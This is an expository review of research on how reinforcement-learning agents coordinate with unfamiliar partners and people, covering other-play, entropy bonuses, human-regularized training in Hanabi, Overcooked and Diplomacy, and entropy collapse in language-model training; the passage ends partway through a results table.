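In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. If one player's red is the other's blue, a rule such as "a red hint means play your newest card" stops working. Hu and colleagues added other-play to their standard method, the simplified action decoder, with and without an auxiliary task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable.

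| Training method | Own partner | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play raised the score with strangers while barely lowering the score with the agents' own partners. The auxiliary task alone helped slightly more, although it doesn't directly address symmetries. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on the literal meaning of hints about their cards.

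The board game club members averaged 15.75 with an agent trained with other-play and the auxiliary task, compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent. Hu and colleagues gave each shuffled deck to two people, one playing with each agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two. Three wrongly played cards ended 45 per cent of its games, compared with 85 per cent of the self-play agent's. The agents came from different sets of training runs, and only the other-play agent had the auxiliary task, so other-play may not account for the whole difference. Still, the test is some evidence that people do better with a partner that avoids arbitrary codes.

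Swapping colours, like swapping ingredients, leaves some codes intact. One of the other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works whatever the colours are called. Other-play also requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) instead presents a neural network that cannot learn to break symmetries. An entropy bonus needs neither a list of symmetries nor a special network, which is much of its appeal.

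### When the agents agree on a poor choice

In the first game, C was safe because it paid the same whatever the partner did. Forkel and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the safe-looking option also requires agreement:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Choose C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Strangers should choose C, because it is the only option that stands out, and they then earn 2 every time. But with a uniformly random partner, A and B are worth 1 each and C only 2/3, so a large bonus makes A and B equally probable and C less so. If greedy agents break the tie between A and B at random, they match half the time and average 1.5. In practice the two probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so each agent would always pick the same one, and some pairs of strangers would always match while others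 never would.

The same arithmetic applies to the ten levers. With a random partner, each of the nine ordinary levers is worth 0.1 and the one with the reduced reward is worth 0.09. The bonus therefore steers the agents away from the only lever on which strangers could agree, and they earn 0.11 on average instead of 0.9. Other-play solves both games because it accounts for strangers being unable to tell the equivalent options apart.

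Training can also fail by making the partner too unreliable. In a game that Forkel and colleagues take from earlier work, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, show Bob the animal and lose 3 points, or quit and take 1 point. Bob can also take 1 point instead of guessing. Using the light as a private code earns 10 points with a familiar partner but loses 10 with one who uses the opposite code. The best policy for strangers is to show the animal, which earns 7.

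With coefficients between 8.1 and 8.5, Alice and Bob both learned to prefer the actions that this policy requires. Between 7.5 and 7.9, they still favoured a code for the light, but Alice's most probable action was already to show the animal, so she never used the light in greedy play. Greedy agents can therefore be compatible at a slightly lower coefficient than the theorem requires.

If showing the animal takes 8 points off the score, it is still the best policy for strangers, scoring 2, but no coefficient led Alice to prefer it. At α = 8, Bob is so random that he guesses correctly only 71 per cent of the time after seeing the animal, so showing it to him is worth about 6.8 points before the deduction. That leaves 3.8 points when the deduction is 3, but −1.2 when it is 8, so Alice gives up and takes 1 point. She would accept the 8-point deduction only if the coefficient were below about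 4, and by then the pair already has a private code.

Switching to greedy play later does not correct this. Bob would then always guess right, but Alice chose her policy while he was still making mistakes.

The method also failed in Yokai, a cooperative card game in which players try to sort face-down cards by colour. The gap between agents' scores with their training partners and with separately trained partners closed only when the entropy coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play. Having these agents play greedily didn't help. Forkel and colleagues acknowledge that other training settings might do better.

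A likely reason is that success takes a long series of coordinated moves. A good first move is worth hardly more than a bad one if everyone acts almost at random afterwards. Exact calculation would still show the difference, but estimates from a limited number of games may miss it.

### Near-perfect agreement in Hanabi

Hanabi gave the best results. Forkel and colleagues used independent PPO, in which each player learns only from its own observations, and a network with memory. They tried entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10 and chose 0.05, then trained four new agents with it so that a lucky choice would not inflate the reported score. In two-player games, the agents averaged 24.48 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with and 24.45 with partners trained separately.

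The previous best score with unfamiliar partners was 24.30, from a version of off-belief learning. This 2021 method begins by training agents to interpret earlier moves as if a random player had made them, so that hints keep only their literal meaning. The improvement is only 0.15 points. It is more surprising that a standard algorithm with one changed setting could match methods designed specifically for zero-shot coordination.

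The table shows how the method did with larger teams. When the agents play with strangers, every player on the team comes from a different training run. The split network processes public information separately from a player's private view of the other hands. The entropy coefficient was 0.05 for all scores except those with five players, where it was 0.08.

| Players | Standard network: own partners | Strangers | Split network: own partners | Strangers |
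|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.49 | 24.46 |
| 3 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 24.66 | 24.55 |
| 4 | 24.34 | 24.10 | 24.55 | 24.30 |
| 5 | 23.32 | 21.27 | 23.73 | 23.59 |

With three players, the standard network beat the best published score of 23.02, but not the 24.47 that Forkel and colleagues got from off-belief agents they trained themselves. With five players, the standard network lost about two points when paired with separately trained agents, while the split network lost almost none. The choice of network can evidently matter as much as the method.

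Agents without memory were also much more likely to develop incompatible codes, even with the same entropy coefficient. They could use only their latest observation and their partner's last action, which Forkel and colleagues suggest forced them to pack more meaning into each move.

### A second setting that matters as much

Some of the improvement in compatibility comes from λ, a setting that controls how PPO estimates an action's advantage. PPO can add up the rewards that followed the action, which gives an estimate that is accurate on average but noisy. Or it can use only the next reward and have a second network, the critic, predict the rest, which is less noisy but carries over the critic's errors. A λ of 1 gives the first method, a λ of 0 gives the second, and values in between blend the two.

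If the critic happens to overrate one of two equivalent codes, it pushes the agents towards that code. The bonus then has to overcome this bias as well as the usual drift towards a convention. The table gives the average greedy scores with strangers in two-player Hanabi.

| λ | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.04 | 20.09 | 20.99 |
| 0.5 | 5.58 | 7.94 | 22.13 |
| 0.8 | 14.36 | 16.18 | 24.32 |
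| 0.9 | 22.78 | 24.48 | 24.13 |
| 0.95 | 22.59 | 24.23 | 14.99 |
| 1 | 23.14 | 14.96 | 10.07 |

At α = 0.05, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.8 reduced the agents' scores with separately trained partners by more than eight points. Their self-play scores were 24.47 at λ = 0.9 and 24.51 at λ = 0.8, so a researcher who tested only self-play would have picked the worse setting. At λ = 1, even the smallest bonus gave a score of 23.14 with separately trained partners, and larger bonuses made the agents play badly with all partners.

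λ and α may partly do the same job. A higher λ makes the advantage estimates noisier and therefore more spread out. If this program normalises advantages, the extra spread weakens the push from rewards, as a larger coefficient would. That would help to explain why α = 0.05 with λ = 1 and α = 0.10 with λ = 0.95 gave almost identical scores, 14.96 and 14.99.

Each cell in the table comes from four training runs. Each of the four agents takes part in half of the pairings, so one incompatible agent can greatly lower the average. If three agents score 24 with one another and nothing with the fourth, the average is 12. The 16.18 average has a standard error of 7.37 points. Another of the paper's tables gives 15.45 instead of 22.78 for α = 0.01 at λ = 0.9. Raising α to 0.05 therefore gained either nine points or less than two, depending on which figure is right. The high scores at 0.05 are more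 reliable, because two sets of runs gave nearly the same result, but it is much less certain that a small bonus does harm.

### Larger bonuses in Overcooked

Forkel and colleagues also trained agents in the five standard Overcooked kitchens. As they raised the entropy coefficient, scores with strangers approached scores with the agents' own partners, whether the agents sampled their actions or played greedily. At high coefficients, the sampling agents scored much lower because they kept making random moves, but their greedy versions still did well. The greedy agents' scores with strangers could keep improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, five times the largest value the researchers had found in earlier Overcooked work.

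The comparison should use greedy scores, because sampled agents can close the gap just by playing equally badly with everyone. The greedy agents' gains must come from the randomness in their training.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) tested a smaller increase in the entropy coefficient, from 0.01 to 0.05, with five self-play agents at each value. In Cramped Room and Forced Coordination, the agents with the larger bonus tended to settle on the same strategy and played well with one another. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, they still scored very poorly with agents they hadn't trained with. A coefficient of 0.05 may be too low for these two kitchens, since the theorem doesn't give the threshold for any particular game.

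The larger bonus also helped in simplified versions of Hanabi with three or four colours. Lauffer and colleagues wondered whether it helped because the game was simpler or because their agents' networks lacked memory. Later results from the full game make both explanations less likely, since the bonus worked with all five colours and worked better when the networks had memory.

### Agreeing with each other or adapting to anyone?

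The agents that agreed with each other in Forced Coordination were not good partners in general. They often scored close to zero when Lauffer and colleagues paired them with agents trained by other methods. They even failed with the self-play agents from the 0.01 group, which differed from them only in the size of the bonus.

This helps us tell whether a larger bonus works by making separate training runs choose the same convention or by widening state coverage, which we cannot tell from the Overcooked scores alone. Gessler and colleagues favour coverage as the explanation for Overcooked in general, and their varied starting states helped agents in Forced Coordination with no change in the bonus.

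If the larger bonus had worked mainly through coverage, the agents in Forced Coordination should have coped better with unfamiliar partners of every kind. They succeeded only with partners from their own group, which looks more like a shared convention. This applies only to a coefficient of 0.05. At 0.50, the agents move far more randomly during training, so coverage could matter much more.

Single-move games provide the clearest evidence that the bonus can work without exposing agents to more situations in training. A player choosing between A, B and C is always in the same situation, so the bonus changes the outcome only by changing which action is best. The evidence from Hanabi is less clear, because random hints and discards also lead to unusual hands and stacks.

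The two explanations are hard to separate in Overcooked, as the Cramped Room layout shows. Lauffer and colleagues searched for a partner that would expose a weakness in a self-play agent that scored 240 with its own partner. To rule out sabotage, they required the new partner to be a sensible teammate for at least one possible agent. With the partner they found, the score fell to 4.6. The self-play agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, but the new partner moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to move.

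This looks like purely a clash of conventions. Ordinary cross-play would not reveal it if all the agents went clockwise, which may be why Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap in this kitchen.

Another experiment in the same kitchen had the opposite result. Lauffer and colleagues trained pairs of agents to score well with their own partners and as badly as possible with each other. With earlier methods, such agents learned to block the plates so that nobody else could finish a soup. Their new method removes the incentive for sabotage by training each agent to maximise only its own team's score, while a separate training partner, called a manipulator, steers what it learns. Two agents trained this way still scored 240 together. They had also played some games with each other during training, so each had practised handling situations that the other created. The kitchen itself therefore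 does not force two capable agents into conflict. The clockwise habit caused trouble for an agent that had never learned to deal with anything else.

In Forced Coordination, agents trained with the new method did almost perfectly with every partner when their job was to collect the onions. Self-play agents could usually collect the onions only if their partner passed them in one particular way. An agent that can collect onions from anywhere has less need to agree with its partner on where to leave them.

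Researchers could separate the two explanations by training four groups of agents, one for each combination of a small or large bonus and ordinary or varied starting states. If the large bonus still helped agents trained from varied starting states, coverage probably wouldn't explain its whole effect. Researchers could also put agents from separate runs in identical situations and compare their greedy choices. Agents that share a convention should mostly choose the same actions, while agents that have learned to adapt could choose differently and still work well together.

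The distinction matters when agents work with people, who have not had the same training and may not share the convention it favours. Neither Forkel and colleagues nor Lauffer and colleagues report testing their agents with people.

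## Must the randomness resemble that of people?

A large entropy bonus can lead separate training runs to the same convention, but it doesn't favour the convention that people use. The bonus keeps an agent close to the uniform policy, which isn't based on how people play. A designer can use the same mathematics to keep the agent close to a model of human play instead.

### Replacing the uniform policy

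The uniform policy gives each of n actions a probability of 1/n. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a policy π from it is

Σ π(a) log(π(a)/(1/n)) = log n − H(π)

Since log n is constant, subtracting α times this divergence has the same effect as adding α times the entropy, so an entropy bonus penalises departures from the uniform policy.

Now let h(a) be the probability that a person would choose action a, and let λ be the weight of a penalty for departing from h. The quantity to maximise is

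Σ π(a)v(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/h(a)) = Σ π(a)[v(a) + λ log h(a)] + λH(π)

The right-hand side is an ordinary entropy bonus with adjusted values, in which an action loses more value the less often people choose it. By the earlier result for the entropy bonus, the best policy chooses each action a with probability proportional to h(a) × exp(v(a)/λ).

Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9, and people choose the first only 10 per cent of the time. The table shows how often an agent would choose the first action under each kind of penalty.

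| Weight of the penalty | Entropy bonus | Human-based penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

With a weight of 0.1, the entropy bonus still makes the more valuable action the more probable one, but the human-based penalty gives the less valuable action a probability of 0.77, so greedy play would choose it. Unlike an entropy bonus, the human-based penalty changes which action is most probable here once its weight exceeds about 0.046.

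Giving up 0.1 points may be sensible if the estimated values come from an imperfect model of the partner. A person may misread an unusual move, and the loss could then be much larger than 0.1.

The human-based penalty can also steer training towards one of several equally good conventions. When two robots must swerve to the same side to pass each other, a large entropy bonus makes each equally likely to go left or right. Suppose instead that training uses the human-based penalty, people go right 90 per cent of the time and a successful pass is worth 1 point. With a penalty weight of 0.2, training can settle only where both robots nearly always go right. With a weight of 0.1, a pair that has already settled on the left can stay there, so a weak penalty does not guarantee the human convention.

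### Human-like play in Diplomacy

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used this penalty in a method called piKL. The program looks ahead from the current position to estimate the value of each move, and is penalised for departing from a policy cloned from human games. They note that if a uniform policy replaces the clone, the method leads to a quantal response equilibrium, in which every player chooses better moves with higher probability.

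The first tests were in chess and Go, where a common search method already includes a similar penalty. Adding search to a clone of chess players rated around 1900 raised its accuracy in predicting their moves from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. For a clone of professional Go players, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. The programs with search also won more than 85 per cent of their games against the clones. Some of a clone's errors therefore arise because it does not plan ahead, not because people make them, and correcting these errors can make the clone both stronger and more like a person.

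The next experiments used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players usually need one another's help to get ahead, but in this version they cannot talk, so they have to infer intentions from moves. With a weight of 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weight of 0.001, it beat unpenalised search on both measures. None of these experiments involved live games with people.

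In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added the penalty to self-play training and ran a tournament with people. During training, each simulated player draws its penalty weight at random, so some stay close to human play and others pursue reward more freely. The final agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as this mixture but uses a low weight for almost all its own moves, so it can prepare for human-like play while playing less like a human itself.

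In the tournament, 62 people played a total of 200 games. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. Four agents played 50 games each. Two were versions of Diplodocus with different weights in training. The third, BRBot, was trained to do as well as possible against clones, without a penalty on its own play. The fourth, DORA, was trained by self-play without human data. The scores below are average percentages, and seven equal players would each score 14.3%.

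| Agent | In games with other AI agents | In games with people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28 | 27 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29 | 26 |
| BRBot | 18 | 23 |
| DORA | 13 | 13 |

The agents that used human data did far better than DORA in games with people. Diplodocus scored only three or four points more than BRBot, and each score had a standard error of about four points. Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament does not clearly separate the two. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

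Another agent started with a policy cloned from people, then trained by self-play without a penalty, and it became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. A penalty that lasts throughout training can prevent this drift. However, Diplomacy is partly competitive, and an agent can also gain by anticipating people's mistakes, so these results don't transfer directly to a shared-reward game.

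### Hanabi with strangers and experts

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tried the approach in a purely cooperative game. They cloned players from about 240,000 two-player Hanabi games on a public website, then built an agent called piKL3 in three steps:

1. Use piKL with several penalty weights to generate new games, and train a human model on them that can play at different skill levels.
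2. Train an agent to score well with this model, with a small penalty for departing from the original clone.
3. During play, let the agent look ahead and change its move only if the search finds a substantially better one.

The baseline was an agent trained with the original clone and no penalty, much like Carroll and colleagues' human-aware agent in Overcooked. Such an agent can exploit the clone's flaws, for example by finding a strange move that makes the clone play better but would only confuse a person.

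In the first experiment, 56 people of varied ability each played with a human expert, the baseline and piKL3 in random order, without knowing which partner was which. The experts had all played for more than 500 hours. To hide the agents' identity, the researchers made the agents pause longer when their action values were close together. A game with three wrongly played cards scored zero.

| Players | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
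|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The full group also included two newcomers. Its averages have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the agents' lead over the human experts is uncertain and the difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance.

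In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the baseline. They reached the full 25 points in 32 per cent of games with piKL3 and 23 per cent with the baseline. The reported p-values are .097 and .058, but the standard errors show that these come from one-sided tests, which check only whether piKL3 is better. Two-sided tests would give about .19 and .12. The tests also treat games by the same expert as unrelated.

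The study is therefore only weak evidence that the human-based penalty improves on training with a clone. It doesn't show whether human data is needed, since both agents used it. Hu, Wu and colleagues also lacked the budget to test the three steps separately.

### How far agents get without human data

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) provide a benchmark that allows this comparison in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They built human proxies for Hanabi from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, a website for enthusiasts. All the games followed the H-group conventions, a collection of strategies that players there learn and combine.

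They first cloned the players, but the clones were fragile. Two copies of a clone playing together scored zero in 11 to 18 per cent of games, and with three players the figure was 66 to 76 per cent. The researchers then trained the clones further by self-play with PPO, adding a penalty for departing from the original clone. The finished proxies scored zero in fewer than 1 per cent of games. Training with this penalty, which is also used to make agents more human-like, can thus make a model of human players more competent.

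The researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train with them. Each entrant registers an experiment in advance and gets 1,000 games. Entrants may train on 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games. These are some of the first two-player results:

| Training method | Used human games? | Average score with proxies | Median score | Error in predicting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
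| Off-belief learning | no | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Training with a clone | yes | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | no | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | no | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Cloning, then PPO with a penalty | yes | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary self-play | no | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Cloning alone | yes | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

Off-belief learning ranked first without using human data, perhaps because any stranger who knows the rules can interpret hints that keep their literal meaning. It did better than methods that used a small sample of human play, but not better than an agent trained with a clone made from the full set of human games, which entrants cannot use. That agent averaged 22.59.

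The last column shows the cross-entropy measure that Carroll and colleagues used, where lower is better. The clone predicted people best and scored worst with the proxies. The agent trained with a clone scored 19.41, but its prediction error was 10.82, far worse than the roughly 3.0 expected from guessing evenly among 20 actions. An agent can evidently learn to work with human-like partners without acting like them. But cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so this agent may still have agreed with people much of the time.

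The comparison does not cover every method fairly. Off-belief learning was represented by agents from earlier work and had no entry in the three-player game. Fictitious Co-Play and self-play were each represented by a single agent, though the Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with 144 partners from 36 training runs. The self-play agent's network had no memory. Forkel and colleagues later got much better results from self-play with a larger entropy bonus and memory, but the first leaderboard has no such agent. Testing one would show whether the convention that a large bonus tends to produce works with human-like partners.

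### Preparing for everyone

An agent that must prepare for a wider range of partners can rely less on any particular habit. Two people who must say the same word, "heads" or "tails", usually succeed because most people say "heads". If 80 per cent do, an agent that knows this can say "heads" and succeed 80 per cent of the time. If the agent has to prepare equally for partners who say either word, it can't do better than 50 per cent. Randomness and variety in training may therefore weaken harmful conventions but also prevent an agent from learning useful ones.

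The Hanabi results by skill level suggest that people face the same trade-off. Human experts averaged 23.14 with other experts, higher than either agent's average with experts, but they did worse than the agents with the group as a whole. Hu, Wu and colleagues suggest that the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which help only if both players know them.

An agent with memory could avoid the trade-off by learning its partner's habits during play, as a cook could with the two codes in OvercookedV2. When there are more possible conventions, it can predict its partner's next action by majority vote among those that still fit what it has seen. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining conventions, so an agent facing 1,000 of them makes at most nine mistakes before it always predicts correctly.

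Nine mistakes might matter little in a long cooking task, but three wrongly played cards end a game of Hanabi. Knowledge of people shortens learning because the agent can start with the conventions people are likely to use. The calculation also assumes that the partner follows one fixed rule. If the agent and a person each copy the other's last word, they can keep swapping words and never match.

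Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to find the likely conventions in Overcooked without human data. Their method, CoMeDi, trains policies one after another, rewarding each new policy for playing well with itself and penalising it for playing well with the most compatible earlier policy. Two cooks who take different routes but divide the work in the same way are compatible, so the method does not count their difference as useful variety.

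This objective can encourage sabotage, because a policy can recognise an unfamiliar partner and stop cooperating. CoMeDi discourages this by starting some training from states reached by a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar partners, and rewarding normal cooperation from there. A policy that stops cooperating in an unusual state therefore loses reward. The final agent trains on the whole set of conventions.

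In Coordination Ring, 25 people averaged 3.68 with the CoMeDi agent and 2.08 with an ordinary self-play agent. They averaged 2.48 with a version of CoMeDi that lacked the mixed states, and 2.24 with an agent trained on policies that only chose different actions. With an expert human partner they averaged 3.25, slightly less than with CoMeDi (p = .045).

To find out which conventions people used, the researchers trained a classifier to match situations from these games to CoMeDi's eight conventions. It assigned 2,349 of 5,000 situations to a single convention with probability above one half. On this measure, 20 people mostly followed the first convention, three followed the eighth and two followed the third, though nobody followed one convention all the time.

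Ordinary self-play had found the first convention, yet the self-play agent had the lowest score. Most players shared this convention, but the agent apparently could not cope when they departed from it. CoMeDi's advantage may come from knowing several conventions or from practising in more states, and Sarkar and colleagues suggest that both contributed. The large effect of the mixed states favours the second explanation, although those states also changed which conventions the method found.

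The counts are approximate because the classifier can recognise only habits that CoMeDi has already discovered, and because people were playing with CoMeDi's agent, which may have drawn them towards its conventions. CoMeDi also has no explicit way to learn one person's habits over time, which the researchers leave to future work.

### The partner people prefer

An agent can score well with people and still be unpleasant to work with. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared an other-play agent with SmartBot, a rule-based program. They expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to prefer it, because its training was meant to prepare it for partners it had not trained with.

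Twenty-nine people played three games with SmartBot and three with the other-play agent, in balanced order and without knowing which agent was which. They rated each game, and at the end compared the two agents on qualities such as trust, reliability and how well player and agent understood each other. Scores did not differ significantly (p = .709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly all the ratings and generally viewed the other-play agent negatively. Other-play training had discouraged one kind of arbitrary convention, but it had not made the agent's intentions easy to follow.

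SmartBot is essentially deterministic, but it isn't a model of individual people. Bard and colleagues say the best hand-coded Hanabi programs use human-style conventions. These may be enough to make a partner understandable even if it doesn't reproduce people's mix of good moves and errors. Most participants considered themselves fairly experienced, so beginners might have judged differently. Scores also rose from the first set of games to the second (p = .009), which suggests people were adapting to their partners or to the game.

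*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with 241 people, looked for properties of Hanabi agents that predict people's preferences. Scores in self-play and cross-play were only weak to moderate predictors. The diversity of an agent's actions predicted preferences better than the score it reached with the person. But an agent can use many different actions over a game while always responding to the same situation in the same way, so this result does not mean that people care about entropy as such.

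### Can a proxy replace people?

Many results in Overcooked and Hanabi depend on human proxies, so it matters how closely scores with a proxy match scores with people. The baseline in the study by Hu, Wu and colleagues averaged 23.19 with its clone, 21.21 with experts and 16.73 with the mixed group. The first score is inflated because the baseline had trained with the clone. But the scores with the two groups of people differed by about 4.5 points, more than twice the difference between the clone and the experts, so no single proxy could have predicted both.

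The Diplomacy tournament also shows that a simulated test can rank agents correctly but get the size of the difference between them wrong. Diplodocus did best and DORA worst both in games with other AI agents and in games with people. But Diplodocus led BRBot by at least ten points with AI agents, and by three or four with people. The AI opponents, however, were a mixture of programs, not proxies built to match the participants.

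AI-only tests can also be a poor guide to how agents compare when they play with people. Siu and colleagues collected published Hanabi scores, including those of a rule-based program called Intentional AI. It averaged 12.6 in self-play and 13.8 with other agents, while other-play averaged 24.1 and 22.5. With people, however, Intentional AI averaged 15.0 and other-play 15.8. The studies used different participants and procedures, so the comparison is only approximate, but such close scores could not have been predicted from either AI-only test.

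The proxies in the Hanabi challenge have more evidence behind them than the early Overcooked clones. The two-player versions correctly predict 63 per cent of the moves in human games they have not seen, compared with 66 and 71 per cent for the clones they started from. They also give hints about as often as people do and have about as much information about the cards they play. But these checks use games between people or between proxies and clones. They do not show how a person would respond to a partner with strange habits, which a proxy has to predict when it is used to test a new agent.

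The source of the human games also limits a proxy. Bard and colleagues noticed informally that online players often abandon a Hanabi game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the records. The two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released average 23.37 points, with none below 13, while the games from the other website average 15.88. An agent that does well with proxies built from the higher-scoring games may have learned to work with skilled enthusiasts but not be ready for a beginner or a game that has gone badly wrong.

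Dizdarević and colleagues say that a full validation would have people play with both the proxies and other people. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers a suitable design, in which 94 people each played two rounds of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two artificial agents. If one of the agents were a proxy, researchers could compare it directly with a human partner. They would also need to test several new agents with both the proxy and people, because a proxy could match people's scores on average and still score highest with an agent that is not the best partner for people.

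## Does the question carry over to language-model agents?

Language models also go through reinforcement learning, and far more people work with them than with Overcooked agents. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the policy gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. During training, these policies also concentrate their probability on fewer tokens, which researchers call entropy collapse.

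### Entropy collapse

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. They used no entropy bonus and no penalty for departing from the starting model. In every run, the average entropy per token dropped sharply and then kept falling to almost zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

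Accuracy R and entropy H followed a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data, but did not differ among the three training algorithms. As entropy approaches zero, accuracy approaches a ceiling of b − a. A fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 0.54a to accuracy, while a further fall to zero adds only 0.11a. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

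Cui and colleagues conclude that the models trade entropy for accuracy. The curve alone cannot establish this, because both quantities change during training. It also doesn't imply that adding randomness would help, since lower entropy goes with higher accuracy throughout. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people working with other models or training data have seen different patterns.

Their explanation for the fall is more general. In an idealised form of policy-gradient training with learning rate η, each update changes the entropy in a situation by approximately

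−η Cov(log π(a|s), A(s,a))

where A is the advantage. The covariance is positive when the more probable tokens also tend to have higher advantages. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an entropy of 0.33. An update that raises the likelier token to 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.20, while one that raises the rarer token to 0.2 increases it to 0.50. Updates of the former kind dominate if the model is usually right when it is confident. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) reports that models were indeed consistently more confident in the answers that training reinforced.

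### Why a plain bonus rewards nonsense

Cui and colleagues tried the ordinary entropy bonus. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 hardly affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than with the other methods. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that entropy exploded by step 40 when a different model was trained with the same coefficient. That model then gave nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary and wrote mostly meaningless text.

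The size of the vocabulary is one cause. *TRE* (2026) compares the roughly 10 actions of an Atari game with a language model's roughly 150,000 tokens. If a policy that is certain of its next action moves 1 per cent of the probability to one sensible alternative, its entropy rises from zero to 0.056. Spreading that 1 per cent over Overcooked's five other actions gives 0.072, and spreading it over 150,000 tokens gives 0.175. A language model's entropy bonus is therefore about three times as large when it spreads the probability over the whole vocabulary as when it moves it to one good alternative.

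A large vocabulary also changes the balance between the bonus and the reward. If one action is worth 5α more than each of the others, the exponential rule gives it a probability of 0.97 among six actions but only 0.001 among 150,000. Random mistakes add up over an answer of several thousand tokens, as they do over a long task in a game.

The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on the starting policy. The bonus keeps an Overcooked agent close to its initial policy, which is usually nearly uniform, but it undoes what a language model has learned from human text by pulling the model towards uniform choice.

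Jiang and colleagues therefore calculate entropy only over the plausible tokens, the smallest set that covers a given share of the probability. They apply the entropy term only at the positions in an answer where entropy is highest, and they pull entropy towards its level at the start of training instead of towards its maximum. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) also restricts the entropy bonus to a smaller set of tokens, and adjusts its coefficient during training.

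### Other ways to slow the collapse

PPO normally gives a model no incentive to raise a token's probability above 1.2 times its old value in one round of updates. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then reach only about 0.012, while the limit hardly affects a token that is already likely. The DAPO method raises this upper limit, and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes it as the first to do so to counter entropy collapse.

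Cui and colleagues act on the few tokens that do most to lower entropy. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random 0.02 per cent of tokens out of each update, drawn from those with very high covariance. KL-Cov instead penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. They compared both with ordinary training and with a higher upper limit on seven mathematics benchmarks. For their largest model, the scores average 45.2 with ordinary training, 46.5 with the higher limit, 50.6 with Clip-Cov and 51.6 with KL-Cov. (The averages printed in the paper differ from these by up to 0.7 points.)

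On the four benchmarks where the models answered greedily, Clip-Cov averaged 58.1 and KL-Cov 54.8, against 52.1 for ordinary training. As with the greedy Overcooked agents, then, the benefit does not depend on acting randomly during the test. KL-Cov also kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary training did. On the fitted curve, entropy that high corresponds to lower accuracy, so the curve describes training without methods like these and is not a limit on what a model can reach.

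Jiang and colleagues found less benefit from these methods. They averaged results over five mathematics benchmarks, scoring both the answer that a model gave most often and its average single answer:

| Training | Most common answer | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 39.9 | 21.3 |
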